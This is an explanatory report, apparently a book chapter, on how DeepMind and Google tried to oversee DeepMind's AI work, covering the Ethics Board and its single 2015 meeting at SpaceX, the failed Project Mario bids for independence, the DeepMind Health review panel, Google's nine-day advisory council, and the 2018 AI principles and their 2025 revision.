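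The most important claim about the written terms appeared five years after the sale, when Hodson reported that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The contract, drawn up by senior barristers in London, stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. If DeepMind ever created AGI, a panel called the Ethics Board would control the core technology. The Verge later summarised this as the board *owning* any AGI, but Hodson wrote only that the board would control it. Under that arrangement, Google could own the technology and collect the profits while the board decided how to use it, much as share classes separate votes from dividends.

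Hodson's account of the agreement comes from one unnamed person familiar with the transaction, who also said that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. A second unnamed person, close to both companies, said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and neither confirmed nor denied that it exists, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. The details about the barristers and the contract's name make the report more believable, but without the text, outsiders cannot check how the contract defined AGI or what the board could do before AGI arrived.

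DeepMind never published the board's membership either. An article reproduced in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (pbokelly, 2016) described a board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and Hassabis said that DeepMind would probably release their names "shortly". A year after Hassabis first faced questions about the board at a press conference, DeepMind still refused to tell The Guardian who the members were, what they discussed, or whether they had officially met.

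### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board had met at least once, on August 14, 2015, in a conference room outside Elon Musk's office at his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk had invested in DeepMind before the sale. *The control key* (2023) reports that he put in $5 million to monitor the company, after Hassabis warned him that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. A few weeks after the warning, Musk described DeepMind to Google's co-founder Larry Page, so he may have helped bring about the sale that ended his stake. His seat on the ethics board gave him another way to monitor the company.

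*Ego, Fear and Money* (ABS News Service, 2023), a longer version of the New York Times article, gives the fullest account of the meeting, citing three unnamed people familiar with it. Google sent its co-founders, Page and Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. The outsiders included Musk, the investor Reid Hoffman, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. DeepMind's founders said they were pushing ahead with the work and knew it carried serious risks.

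Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could cause a surge in disinformation and take so many jobs that the public would turn on Google. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said that AI would create more jobs than it took away.

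Several things help explain why the account records no decision. The participants disagreed about whether there was a serious problem. Page and Musk had quarrelled at Musk's birthday party a month or so earlier, when Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. The subject of Suleyman's talk, how Google should share its wealth, was a poor fit for a board created to oversee AGI. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone asked the members to approve or reject a particular project.

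ABS News Service reports that the board never met again. Yet in January 2016, five months after the SpaceX meeting, Hassabis told reporters that DeepMind had convened its ethics board and that this was "progressing very well". He said its purpose for now was to educate the members, and that nothing major enough to warrant an announcement had happened. This could be a generous description of one meeting, or Hassabis may still have expected more meetings. Hodson's source, who said the founders were on the board in 2019, may have been describing a panel that formally existed but did not meet. DeepMind may also have replaced the SpaceX group with a different one.

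Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book on superintelligence, defended the board's slow start. He told The Guardian that since the board was meant for long-term issues, it was more important to do it well than to do it quickly. His argument is reasonable for a board whose main power would begin with AGI. But the founders had wanted the board in place before it was needed, and it couldn't learn how to judge the lab's work without meeting.

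By the time of Hassabis's press conference, Musk was also backing a competitor. Emails that a lawsuit made public, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show that on June 24, 2015, seven weeks before the SpaceX meeting, he answered "Agree on all" to Sam Altman's proposal for a new AI lab. Musk's role was still undecided, and Altman wrote that even public support would help with recruiting. On November 20, Altman wrote that the plan was to put Musk, himself and Ilya Sutskever, then a Google researcher, on the lab's board of directors. The lab became OpenAI. Hoffman backed it too, so at least two of the outsiders who had heard about DeepMind's work were soon funding its rival.

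Musk's reason for this sounded sincere, as he feared what Google would do with AGI and had lost his influence over DeepMind. That fear made him a motivated overseer, but it also gave him a reason to compete. Company directors normally have to disclose such conflicts and stay out of related decisions. DeepMind has published no such rule for its ethics board. Even if Musk took nothing useful from the meeting, DeepMind could hardly keep telling him its plans.

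### Whether the board could have stopped a project

Suppose DeepMind had built a system that its safety researchers considered dangerous, and Google wanted to release it. To prevent the release, the board's members would have needed to learn of the danger in time, be willing to object, have authority over the release, and have some recourse if Google went ahead anyway.

Google appears to have controlled the appointments. Nature World News (2016) reported that when someone asked Suleyman what gave Google the right to choose the members without oversight, he replied that he had put the same point to Page. At the SpaceX meeting, however, the three founders and three named outsiders could have outvoted the three Google leaders if each person had held a vote. That majority would have given little protection if Google could replace members who voted against it. Any rules on voting and removal are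 not public.

The founders' seats would have helped guard against Google misusing the technology, since the founders knew it better than anyone and wanted to limit Google's power over it. They would have been much less reliable judges of whether DeepMind itself was building something reckless.

Outside members would have depended on the founders for information. At SpaceX they heard presentations from the people whose work they were supposed to oversee. A board that met once would probably have learned of a dangerous release at about the same time as the public. To catch a dangerous project early, it would have needed regular reports, access to test results, and researchers who could contact it without their managers' permission. Nature World News reported that Google was building a team of academics, economists and lawyers to work on the risks, but the team had only three or four people.

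Accounts of the board's authority differ. In 2014 Ars Technica, in an article quoted in Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority*, reported that the board could determine how Google was allowed to use AI research. Tallinn said it would "oversee and consult", which could mean giving advice that Google was free to ignore. Hodson's source described actual control, but only over AGI. That limit could have left many releases outside the board's control, since a model like the invented lab's can do enormous harm without being AGI. Someone would also have had to declare that AGI had arrived. If that was up to Google, it could have prevented the board from ever gaining control by insisting that each new system fell short.

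Even a well-written contract would have been difficult to enforce. As a party to the agreement, DeepMind could in principle have sued Google for breaking it. But Google was DeepMind's only shareholder and could normally have replaced any directors who wanted to sue. Google could also have tried to rewrite the contract, since it controlled the companies on both sides. The lawyers may have anticipated this. English law lets the parties to a contract give an outsider the right to enforce it, so the agreement could have given that right to the founders personally or to the board's members. Whether it did is one of the most important unknowns about the arrangement.

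The founders could also have resigned in protest and taken staff with them, which would have hurt Google badly. This may have been their strongest leverage, because many employees felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google. But the founders and early employees had to stay for years to collect their full proceeds from the sale, and Hodson estimates that Hassabis's stock was worth about £100 million. Resigning would also have left the technology with Google.

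Publicity might also have helped, but journalists and customers can't easily accuse a company of breaking an agreement they have never seen, or of ignoring a board whose members they can't name. By 2017 the founders were trying to get DeepMind out of Google.

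## DeepMind's failed attempt to gain legal independence from Google

The attempt began in 2015, and people inside DeepMind called it Project Mario. Over six years the founders pursued three legal structures, each meant to stop Google from deciding alone what happened to DeepMind's technology, but none of them took effect.

The fullest account is in Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*. Colossus published the relevant excerpt in March 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, so he may see the negotiation largely from DeepMind's side.

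Other reporting supports the outline, but Mallaby is the main source for the exact board seats and sums of money. The Wall Street Journal revealed the talks in May 2021, after they had failed. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* reproduces parts of that article, which said that the founders had sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) adds that a partial spinout was among the options. Parmy Olson, who wrote the Journal's article, returned to the subject in her book *Supremacy*. Her summary for Next Big Idea Club, *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, also says that Hassabis spent years on a plan to break away.

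### Nine directors

In 2015 Google placed itself under a new holding company, Alphabet. Most of its businesses stayed inside Google, but some experimental projects could become separate companies under the same parent, as the self-driving car unit Waymo soon did. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to do the same. Three people familiar with the effort have said that Alphabet executives, including its finance chief Ruth Porat, opposed him. The executives thought AI was too strategic to separate from Google. They also pointed out that Waymo could expect many customers, while DeepMind had only Google.

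DeepMind proposed becoming a semi-independent Alphabet company with nine directors: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. The talks produced a term sheet in 2016. A term sheet summarises a deal's main points before lawyers write the contract and usually leaves both sides free to back out.

The board would have had three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents, so a majority required five votes. If DeepMind's directors had wanted to hold back a system that Alphabet's directors wanted to sell, each side would have needed two of the independents to win. DeepMind could therefore have overruled its owner, which an ordinary subsidiary cannot do, but Alphabet could also have pushed through a release that all three DeepMind directors opposed.

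The independent board members would have decided every serious dispute, so a lot depended on who chose them. If Alphabet could veto candidates, it could keep out anyone likely to defy it. If the founders chose them, the board might have been tough on Google but lenient toward DeepMind's own research. The independent members would also have needed their own way to learn about dangerous projects, which the earlier ethics board seems to have lacked.

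Alphabet's ownership could have undermined the arrangement too. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove a director mid-term. If the new company was British and Alphabet held all the shares, Alphabet could have begun replacing the independent directors soon after they outvoted it. Special voting rights or a separate agreement can guard against this, but someone has to negotiate them. The Act also requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, unless the company has other purposes. Without a safety mission in the company's constitution, even the independent directors would have had a duty to consider Alphabet's interests.

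A subsidiary's board also can't force the parent company to keep funding it. If Alphabet had disliked a decision by DeepMind's board, it could have accepted the vote and cut DeepMind's budget.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products, which was a serious problem for the proposal. Google's search engine could carry on as before if Waymo refused to share an invention, but if DeepMind refused, a rival might improve its products while Google lacked technology that another Alphabet company had. Mallaby describes considerable tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017, and a LessWrong *Book review* of the biography concludes that Pichai sounded a bit myopic about AI's potential. But Pichai didn't need to believe in AGI to want to keep control of DeepMind, because the ordinary uses of AI were reason enough.

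### A company without owners

The founders next wanted to go much further and make DeepMind what they called a "global interest company", using the British form of a company limited by guarantee. It would have had no shares and paid no dividends. According to the Journal's sources, the founders thought a single corporate entity shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

Google could not have taken DeepMind's profits, and no other company could have bought control of it. DeepMind could also have made its mission its legal purpose. Under the Companies Act, its directors would then have had to try to achieve that mission, even when a different decision would have earned more.

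Control would have passed to the company's members, so the structure could have taken AGI away from Google and still left it with a handful of people. The founders therefore needed a good answer to who the members would be. If the three founders were the only members, they would have escaped Google without having to answer to anyone else. Outside members might have supervised them better, but someone would have had to choose those outsiders and their successors.

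Hassabis may not have wanted to share control widely. Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive proposed over dinner that if either lab got close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two teams should work together, so that neither lab would cut corners on safety. Hassabis declined. He may have had good reasons, since promising to share secrets with a rival is risky and he had little cause to trust OpenAI. But he seems to have objected to control by a single organisation most strongly when that organisation was Google.

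### The plan to walk away

Hassabis and Suleyman planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors in case Google refused to let DeepMind leave. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion of it. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), based on an interview with Mallaby, reports that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to push Google to let DeepMind go.

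Hoffman was a surprising ally because he had attended the ethics board's meeting at SpaceX and then helped to fund OpenAI. A passage from Mallaby's book, quoted in the *Book review*, describes Hassabis as angry that Hoffman and Musk had listened to DeepMind's plans and then double-crossed him. Hassabis took Hoffman's pledge anyway, which suggests that he badly wanted to leave Google or that few people could offer that much money.

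The sum was large for DeepMind at the time. Hodson reports that the lab lost £282 million, or roughly $360 million, in 2017. Hoffman's pledge alone would have covered losses of that size for almost three years, and the full $5 billion for almost 14. But by 2019 the lab's annual loss had reached £477 million, about $660 million, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. At that level, $5 billion would have lasted seven and a half years, or only four and a half if losses had kept growing by about 30% a year, as they had since 2017.

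These figures probably make the plan look better than it was. DeepMind billed £54 million to other Alphabet companies in 2017, and it could have lost that income after a hostile separation. It would also have needed another source of computing power. According to the *Book review*, Hassabis chose Google in 2014 mainly because it could provide enough.

The global interest company made fundraising even harder because it had no shares to sell. Outside backers could have given or lent it money, or paid for access to the technology. Lenders would have wanted repayment with interest, and customers would have wanted a useful product. So the company could have come under commercial pressure even without shareholders, though its backers could not have voted to replace the directors.

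### DeepMind's own sources of money

DeepMind also looked for ways to earn money. Its most ambitious plan was to use AI for financial trading. In December 2015 a team from the asset manager BlackRock came to London to discuss it, and the two sides envisioned a project called DeepTick. DeepMind later continued alone, with more than 20 researchers and engineers. One former employee said the system sometimes beat the market in simulations, but markets proved difficult to predict and Hassabis had other priorities. The project gradually ended without becoming a business.

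Healthcare looked more promising because it brought in customers from outside Google. DeepMind set up a health division under Suleyman in 2016. He hoped to earn performance-based fees from Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, and by the end of 2017 he had agreements with four large hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that DeepMind's would become part of Google's effort. Hodson found that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals only three days' notice.

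Other projects saved Google money rather than earning it from outside. DeepMind's software helped cool data centres and extend the battery life of Android phones. DeepMind said in 2016 that it had cut Google's energy bill by 40%, but some insiders told Hodson that such claims were exaggerated.

DeepMind could not have bought its independence directly with money from these projects, because Google owned whatever DeepMind earned and would have owned any trading system it built. Revenue could still have helped in the negotiation by showing outside investors that the lab could support itself and by answering the complaint that it had only one customer, though it might also have made Google keener to keep the lab. DeepMind never solved the single-customer problem. British filings show that its revenue over the five years to 2024, more than $7.8 billion, all came from other parts of Google.

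### The announcement in Scotland

At a retreat in Scotland in June 2017, DeepMind's leaders told their staff that they planned to break away from Google. They did not yet have a binding agreement.

The announcement may have been a bargaining move. Once hundreds of researchers expected independence, Google risked disappointing them by refusing it, and some might leave. Hassabis may also have thought that the deal was close. Either way, if the plan failed, he would have to explain to the researchers why he had promised something that only Google could grant, and his influence depended on their loyalty. The public didn't learn about the talks for another four years, so public opinion did little to help the founders.

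### Separating research from products

The third structure was meant to address Pichai's objection. DeepMind's applied work, which put AI into products, would move into Google. The research and the people doing it would move to an organisation outside Google, and Google would receive a licence to use the technology so that it kept what its products needed.

The outcome then depended on the terms of the licence. If it covered everything the lab invented, Google could have taken and sold a system that the lab considered too dangerous to release, and the researchers' independence would not have protected anyone. If the lab could withhold such systems, Google would have been paying for research that it might not receive, and the withheld systems could well have been the most valuable ones. A compromise could have let Google use a system internally but not sell it, or given the decision to an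 outside panel, which would have brought back the problem of choosing a panel that both sides trusted.

Research and products were also becoming harder to separate. A program that plays Go is clearly research and a tool that saves phone batteries is clearly a product, but a large language model can be both. A lab may train one to study intelligence and then turn it into a chatbot with comparatively little extra work. Under this structure, a lab's most important model might have been classified as either research or a product.

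In 2018 the talks produced a second term sheet, which included $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years, far more than the founders could expect from outsiders. This averaged $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss. If the final contract had made the payments unconditional, the ten-year commitment would also have dealt with a weakness of the nine-member board, because Google could not have punished an unwelcome decision by cutting DeepMind's next budget.

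The $15 billion looks much smaller now that OpenAI has projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 alone, as Axios reports. An independent DeepMind that wanted to stay at the frontier would probably have needed more money from Google well before the ten years ended, and Google could then have asked for new terms.

The three structures compare as follows. Where the negotiators' terms are unknown, the entries describe what the legal form would normally imply.

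| | Nine-member board | Global interest company | Research outside, products inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Alphabet | Nobody, as it has no shares | Google owns the applied work but not the research organisation |
| Votes | Three each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independents | Members choose the directors | Google controls the products, and a separate board controls research |
| Funding | Alphabet's budget | Gifts, loans or contracts | Mainly Google, in return for the licence |
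| Google's access to the technology | Through ownership, subject to the board | Only by contract | Direct for applied work, by licence for research |

Of the three options, the global interest company would have separated DeepMind from Google most completely, but Google had the least reason to accept it. The split was easier for Google to accept and could have given the researchers real protection, but only if the licence allowed them to say no.

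### DeepMind's bargaining power

Google owned DeepMind's intellectual property and employed its staff. If the founders had quit, they would have had to leave their code, trained models and patents behind. The ethics agreement that Hodson described might have restricted what Google did with AGI, but it gave the founders no right to take existing technology with them. Their plan to walk away therefore amounted to starting a new lab with some of the same people.

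DeepMind's staff were valuable because a team that has built a system once can usually build it again faster. OpenAI had also shown since 2015 that a new lab could attract leading researchers. The staff's loyalty to Hassabis gave him some power over Google, but employees who admired him did not necessarily want to give up their Google shares and access to Google's computers to follow him. A source close to DeepMind told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full proceeds from the sale.

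A threat is worth roughly the damage it would do multiplied by the chance that someone carries it out. Suppose a walkout would have cost Google $10 billion, and Google put the chance of one at 20%. Removing the threat would then have been worth $2 billion to Google, but not the loss of a lab it valued at $20 billion. Hoffman's pledge could raise the chance of a walkout, but little else did. Hassabis disliked raising money and had sold DeepMind partly to avoid it. Hodson judged in 2019 that he was unlikely to leave, and Google's executives knew him well enough to come to the same conclusion.

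DeepMind's successes did not clearly improve its bargaining position with Google. AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and made the lab famous. The win made DeepMind's researchers more attractive to outside backers, but it also strengthened the argument that AI was too important for Google to give away.

Delay also favoured Google, which kept full ownership of DeepMind during the talks while DeepMind's growing losses made it more dependent. The founders lost support at the top of Alphabet too. Larry Page, whom Hodson describes as a sympathiser and the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, stepped down as chief executive in December 2019, and Pichai, who had objected to the separation, succeeded him. Around the same time, Suleyman, who according to the *Book review* had pushed hardest of DeepMind's leaders for an ethics and safety board, moved to a job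 at Google.

This makes Google's long negotiation more surprising than DeepMind's failure. Google may have seriously considered the $15 billion deal, perhaps because Page was sympathetic. It may also have kept talking because discussing a term sheet took little effort and the founders were less likely to leave if they expected independence soon.

### Google's case

Google had paid DeepMind's founders and investors for the whole company in 2014, then covered its large losses for years without demanding much revenue. When the founders proposed a nonprofit-style structure, Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had spent on DeepMind, according to TechYes. Most owners would object for the same reason. Alphabet's directors also had duties to their own stockholders, so they would have needed a good business reason to give a valuable subsidiary to a company that nobody owned.

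Independence might also have made DeepMind less accountable. Alphabet published its accounts, answered to regulators and had shareholders who could sue. These are weak protections against a dangerous AI system, but a new company overseen by people its founders had helped choose might have had even fewer. Google could reasonably doubt that humanity would be safer if Hassabis made the decisions instead of Pichai.

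Later events also supported Pichai's view that Google needed the technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google feared for its search business. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, under Hassabis. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that the changes would speed up progress in AI and help them develop it safely and responsibly. If DeepMind had been independent, Google would have had to ask for its help under a licence. That might still have worked, since Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its products without owning OpenAI, although this left Microsoft dependent on a partner it did not control.

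Google's argument about money doesn't explain why it failed to keep its original commitment. It had agreed in 2014 that an independent board would oversee DeepMind's AGI, and the board appears to have met once. The founders were therefore asking for protection that Google had accepted in principle and then failed to provide, not simply trying to undo a sale they regretted. Full legal separation was much more than Google had promised, but Google could have kept its promise by giving a working board some authority.

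Google has been willing to support an independent company started by one of its scientists. In August 2026 its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google will invest in the company and supply it with cloud computing. Dean suggested that he would be freer there to make decisions that weren't in the company's purest financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted much the same freedom, but Dean was starting a new company, and Google kept the Gemini models and the lab that made them.

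### The end of the talks

Google called off the negotiations in April 2021. Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort to gain a more autonomous structure was over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The founders had originally asked for a board on which Alphabet held a third of the seats.

In a public statement that made the episode sound less dramatic, a DeepMind spokesperson said the lab had explored different structures "within the Alphabet group" and had kept its operational autonomy. That description fits the proposed nine-member board, which would have stayed inside Alphabet, but it fits the other proposals poorly and the $5 billion plan hardly at all.

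Commentators still disagree about whether DeepMind could have survived alone. Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026) argues that an alternative to Google is difficult to imagine, since only a handful of companies could provide the money and infrastructure for AGI. The LessWrong review points to OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that raising enough as an independent company was hard but possible. However, both raised the money by selling investors a share of the returns, which a global interest company could not have done. Axios suggests that Google's ownership could now be Hassabis's biggest advantage, because DeepMind is the only major lab that isn't pursuing a stock market listing while it competes. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing advertisements, Hassabis said he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money.

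### Hassabis's verdict

Hassabis told Mallaby he had come to believe that a structure requiring no trust was unrealistic. He now thinks he can do more for safety by using his influence inside Google than by trying to bind the company legally.

The history of Project Mario partly supports him. Every proposed structure left an important decision to the judgement of two independent directors, the members of a company without owners, or whoever interpreted the licence. Nobody could have written a contract in 2016 that anticipated every system a lab might build in 2026. People might have spent years arguing over the terms of a contract that they might have managed without if they had trusted each other. Hassabis also gained power that no proposal had offered him when the 2023 merger put him in charge of Google's main AI research, including the part that had never belonged to DeepMind.

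But a structure can be useful without removing the need for trust. With the nine-member board, DeepMind would have had to trust two of the three independent members, whereas as a subsidiary it has to trust Google about everything. A legal right also matters most when trust has broken down and personal influence is likely to be weakest. Hassabis reached his conclusion after six years of trying to get such a right, and he has an obvious reason to think well of the arrangement he ended up with.

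Influence also depends on who has it and what job he holds. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Pichai. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a report that Hassabis was not forced out and had left daily operations about a year earlier because he found management unfulfilling. Nolan's (2026) *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* nonetheless cites three DeepMind engineers who said the change moved power toward Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

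In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis say that in his new role Hassabis will advise the lab's leaders and work with Pichai on AGI strategy. Hassabis writes that it will give him time to "help influence what is to come". Neither mentions any power to stop a release.

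## Google's outside review panels and written AI principles

While DeepMind's founders negotiated for independence from Google, the two companies also tried milder ways of limiting what they did with AI. They invited outsiders to inspect their work or advise on it, reviewed contracts internally, and published principles. Google could accept all of these measures without giving up shares or board seats, and could end them without anyone else's approval.

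### The health panel

DeepMind announced a panel of Independent Reviewers in 2016, together with its new health division. The division's app, Streams, used hospital records, and many people feared that Google would get hold of those records. Nine people with some public standing joined the panel, and Julian Huppert of Jesus College, Cambridge, chaired it.

The reviewers had unusual freedom. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that they could see anything except confidential patient data, tell the press whatever they liked, and commission investigations at DeepMind's expense. Their only real obligation was to publish an annual report, and DeepMind had no say in what they wrote. They worked unpaid at first. Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017) reported a budget of £50,000 and first-year spending of £59,315.

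Some of that money paid a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the locks on the data centre. The panel published the firm's findings in full, including a few minor failings. It also hired a lawyer to judge whether DeepMind had broken the law when London's Royal Free hospital gave it patient records. Huppert thinks DeepMind didn't know whom the panel had chosen until afterwards. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind had acted lawfully, and Britain's data protection regulator later found that the hospital was the one at fault. The panel could investigate DeepMind's work for itself, whereas the ethics board that met at SpaceX had relied on what the founders told it.

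But the panel could not block a product or a contract, and DeepMind controlled who joined it. Under rules agreed by 2018, the panel's chair and a DeepMind representative nominated new reviewers, and DeepMind's head of applied AI decided whether to appoint them. Reviewers would be paid about £6,000 a year and would have to give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

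In its second annual report, in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how DeepMind Health would make money. The panel had seen no plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising, but the division had no settled business model, and the panel warned that people would suspect a hidden profit motive. It worried that hospitals could get locked in to DeepMind's systems even after the systems stopped being good value, though it found DeepMind's use of open standards encouraging. It also noticed that DeepMind promised on its website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", while its breast-screening research was going to use Google's cloud. The panel thought Google's cloud was secure, but it wanted DeepMind to explain what "connected" meant.

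The panel's most important questions were about ownership. It asked whether DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could drop the promise. It recommended looking for ways to make public commitments, even those that were not legally binding, survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owner.

King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, thanked the reviewers for their "robust challenges" and said DeepMind was working on its business model. His closest answer to the questions about ownership was that DeepMind's contracts left hospitals in full control of their data. This was a real protection, but DeepMind had also made voluntary promises beyond its contracts, and the panel wanted to know what would happen to those.

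### Whose reputation the reviewers served

A common complaint about outside reviewers is that they serve their own reputations, finding fault so that they look independent rather than bought, while the company has to live with the headlines. Huppert's experience partly supports this. He found that journalists sometimes exaggerated the panel's criticisms because they were used to sanitised reports and assumed that any published fault was a sign of something worse.

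However, DeepMind had asked for criticism. Suleyman and King (2017) explained in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the company had picked people "who could be angry and critical". Huppert describes the panel as a sort of watchdog, whose job included publicising failings. A company that wants the public to trust such a panel has to accept some bad publicity, because people have little reason to believe praise from reviewers who never criticise.

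The panel's findings also don't seem designed to attract headlines. During a scandal, it published a legal opinion that cleared DeepMind, and in 2018 it wrote that it did not believe the company had a hidden agenda. The privacy campaigners at medConfidential thought the panel was far too soft and compared its first report to a child's alibi that depends on asking his mother.

The panel turned out to be right about ownership within five months. On November 13, 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) called the move a "major milestone". Research Professional News reported that the panel closed as a result. DeepMind's main laboratory took back the health research and Google Health took the applied work, but according to Huppert, neither set up anything equivalent to the panel. Alphabet's reorganisation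 eliminated the division that the panel reviewed, so the company never had to overrule the reviewers.

Huppert thinks the panel was an excellent experiment with mixed results. It led DeepMind Health to change how it involved patients and gathered clinical evidence, and some of those improvements outlasted it. But its freedom to publish had an unexpected drawback. The reviewers could inspect the division's code, but because they had signed no confidentiality agreements, DeepMind couldn't tell them about plans covered by such agreements at Alphabet, which would decide the division's future.

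### An advisory council that lasted nine days

Google's next attempt covered the whole company. On March 26, 2019, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Its eight members included a philosopher, a privacy economist and a former diplomat. Walker wrote that they would consider difficult questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. He did not mention a budget, a right to see documents or a role in approving products.

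One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that on April 1 a group of employees published an open letter demanding her removal over views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Thousands of people signed a petition against her. Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) adds that another member had already resigned and that the presence of a drone company's chief executive had revived worries about military work. Google ended the council on April 4, saying it would find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

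Google had a reasonable case for appointing James, because conservatives would have little reason to respect a council that left them out. The employees' objection was relevant too, since the council was supposed to advise on fairness. But the dispute was about the members because the council had no powers and had done no work that people could argue about instead. It could offer Google only its members' reputations, which became a liability within a week.

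### The 2018 principles

Google's employees had already forced a bigger change a year earlier. In 2018 they learned that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel the work and that dozens resigned the next month. On June 7 Google published seven AI principles and listed four kinds of AI it would not build or deploy. It called the principles "concrete standards" that would actively govern its research and products.

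One of the four exclusions covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Missile guidance software clearly falls under this, but software that analyses drone footage is harder to classify because the same program could help find flood survivors or choose targets. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The exclusion was therefore narrower than the ban on military uses that DeepMind's founders had reportedly obtained in 2014, but it applied to all of Google.

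The principles had some effect. Google did not pursue further work on Maven, and *Why I left Google DeepMind* says the principles led it to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. DeepMind went further than its parent that year, when the lab, its founders and Google's Jeff Dean publicly pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

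However, Google could change the principles without outside approval. It wrote them, decided what they meant, and in the same document promised "a willingness to adapt our approach". The principles protected people as long as Google's leaders agreed with them or feared the reaction to dropping them.

### What Google removed in 2025

Google rewrote the principles in February 2025. *Responsible AI*, the announcement Hassabis co-wrote, replaced the old list with three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

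| What Google would not pursue in 2018 | What replaced it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI likely to cause overall harm; where there was a material risk, the benefits had to substantially outweigh it | Google assesses whether the benefits substantially outweigh the potential risks |
| Weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people | Nothing specific |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing specific |
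| AI whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Google's work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of both |

Google argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and industry bodies had since published their own standards, and that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. Hassabis told TIME that the world had become more dangerous and that people could no longer assume democratic values would win. But he also said that "nothing's changed about our principles," because Google had always weighed benefits against harms.

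Hassabis is right that Google promised in 2018 to weigh benefits against harms, but its bans on weapons and surveillance limited that weighing until Google removed them in 2025. Suppose an army wants software to pick targets, and Google's reviewers think it would shorten a war and save lives. The 2018 rules would still have required them to refuse, because the software's main purpose is to help injure people. Now they can approve it if they judge the benefits large enough. The reviewers may well be right in a particular case, but a ban is useful because it still applies when managers have convinced themselves that an exception is justified.

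The revision also ended what remained of the 2014 promise. The 2023 merger with Google Brain had blurred which technology counted as DeepMind's, so the company-wide exclusion had become the clearer protection for Gemini, the family of models the merged lab built.

### The Pentagon agreement

In July 2025, five months after the revision, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and all four contracts provided for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

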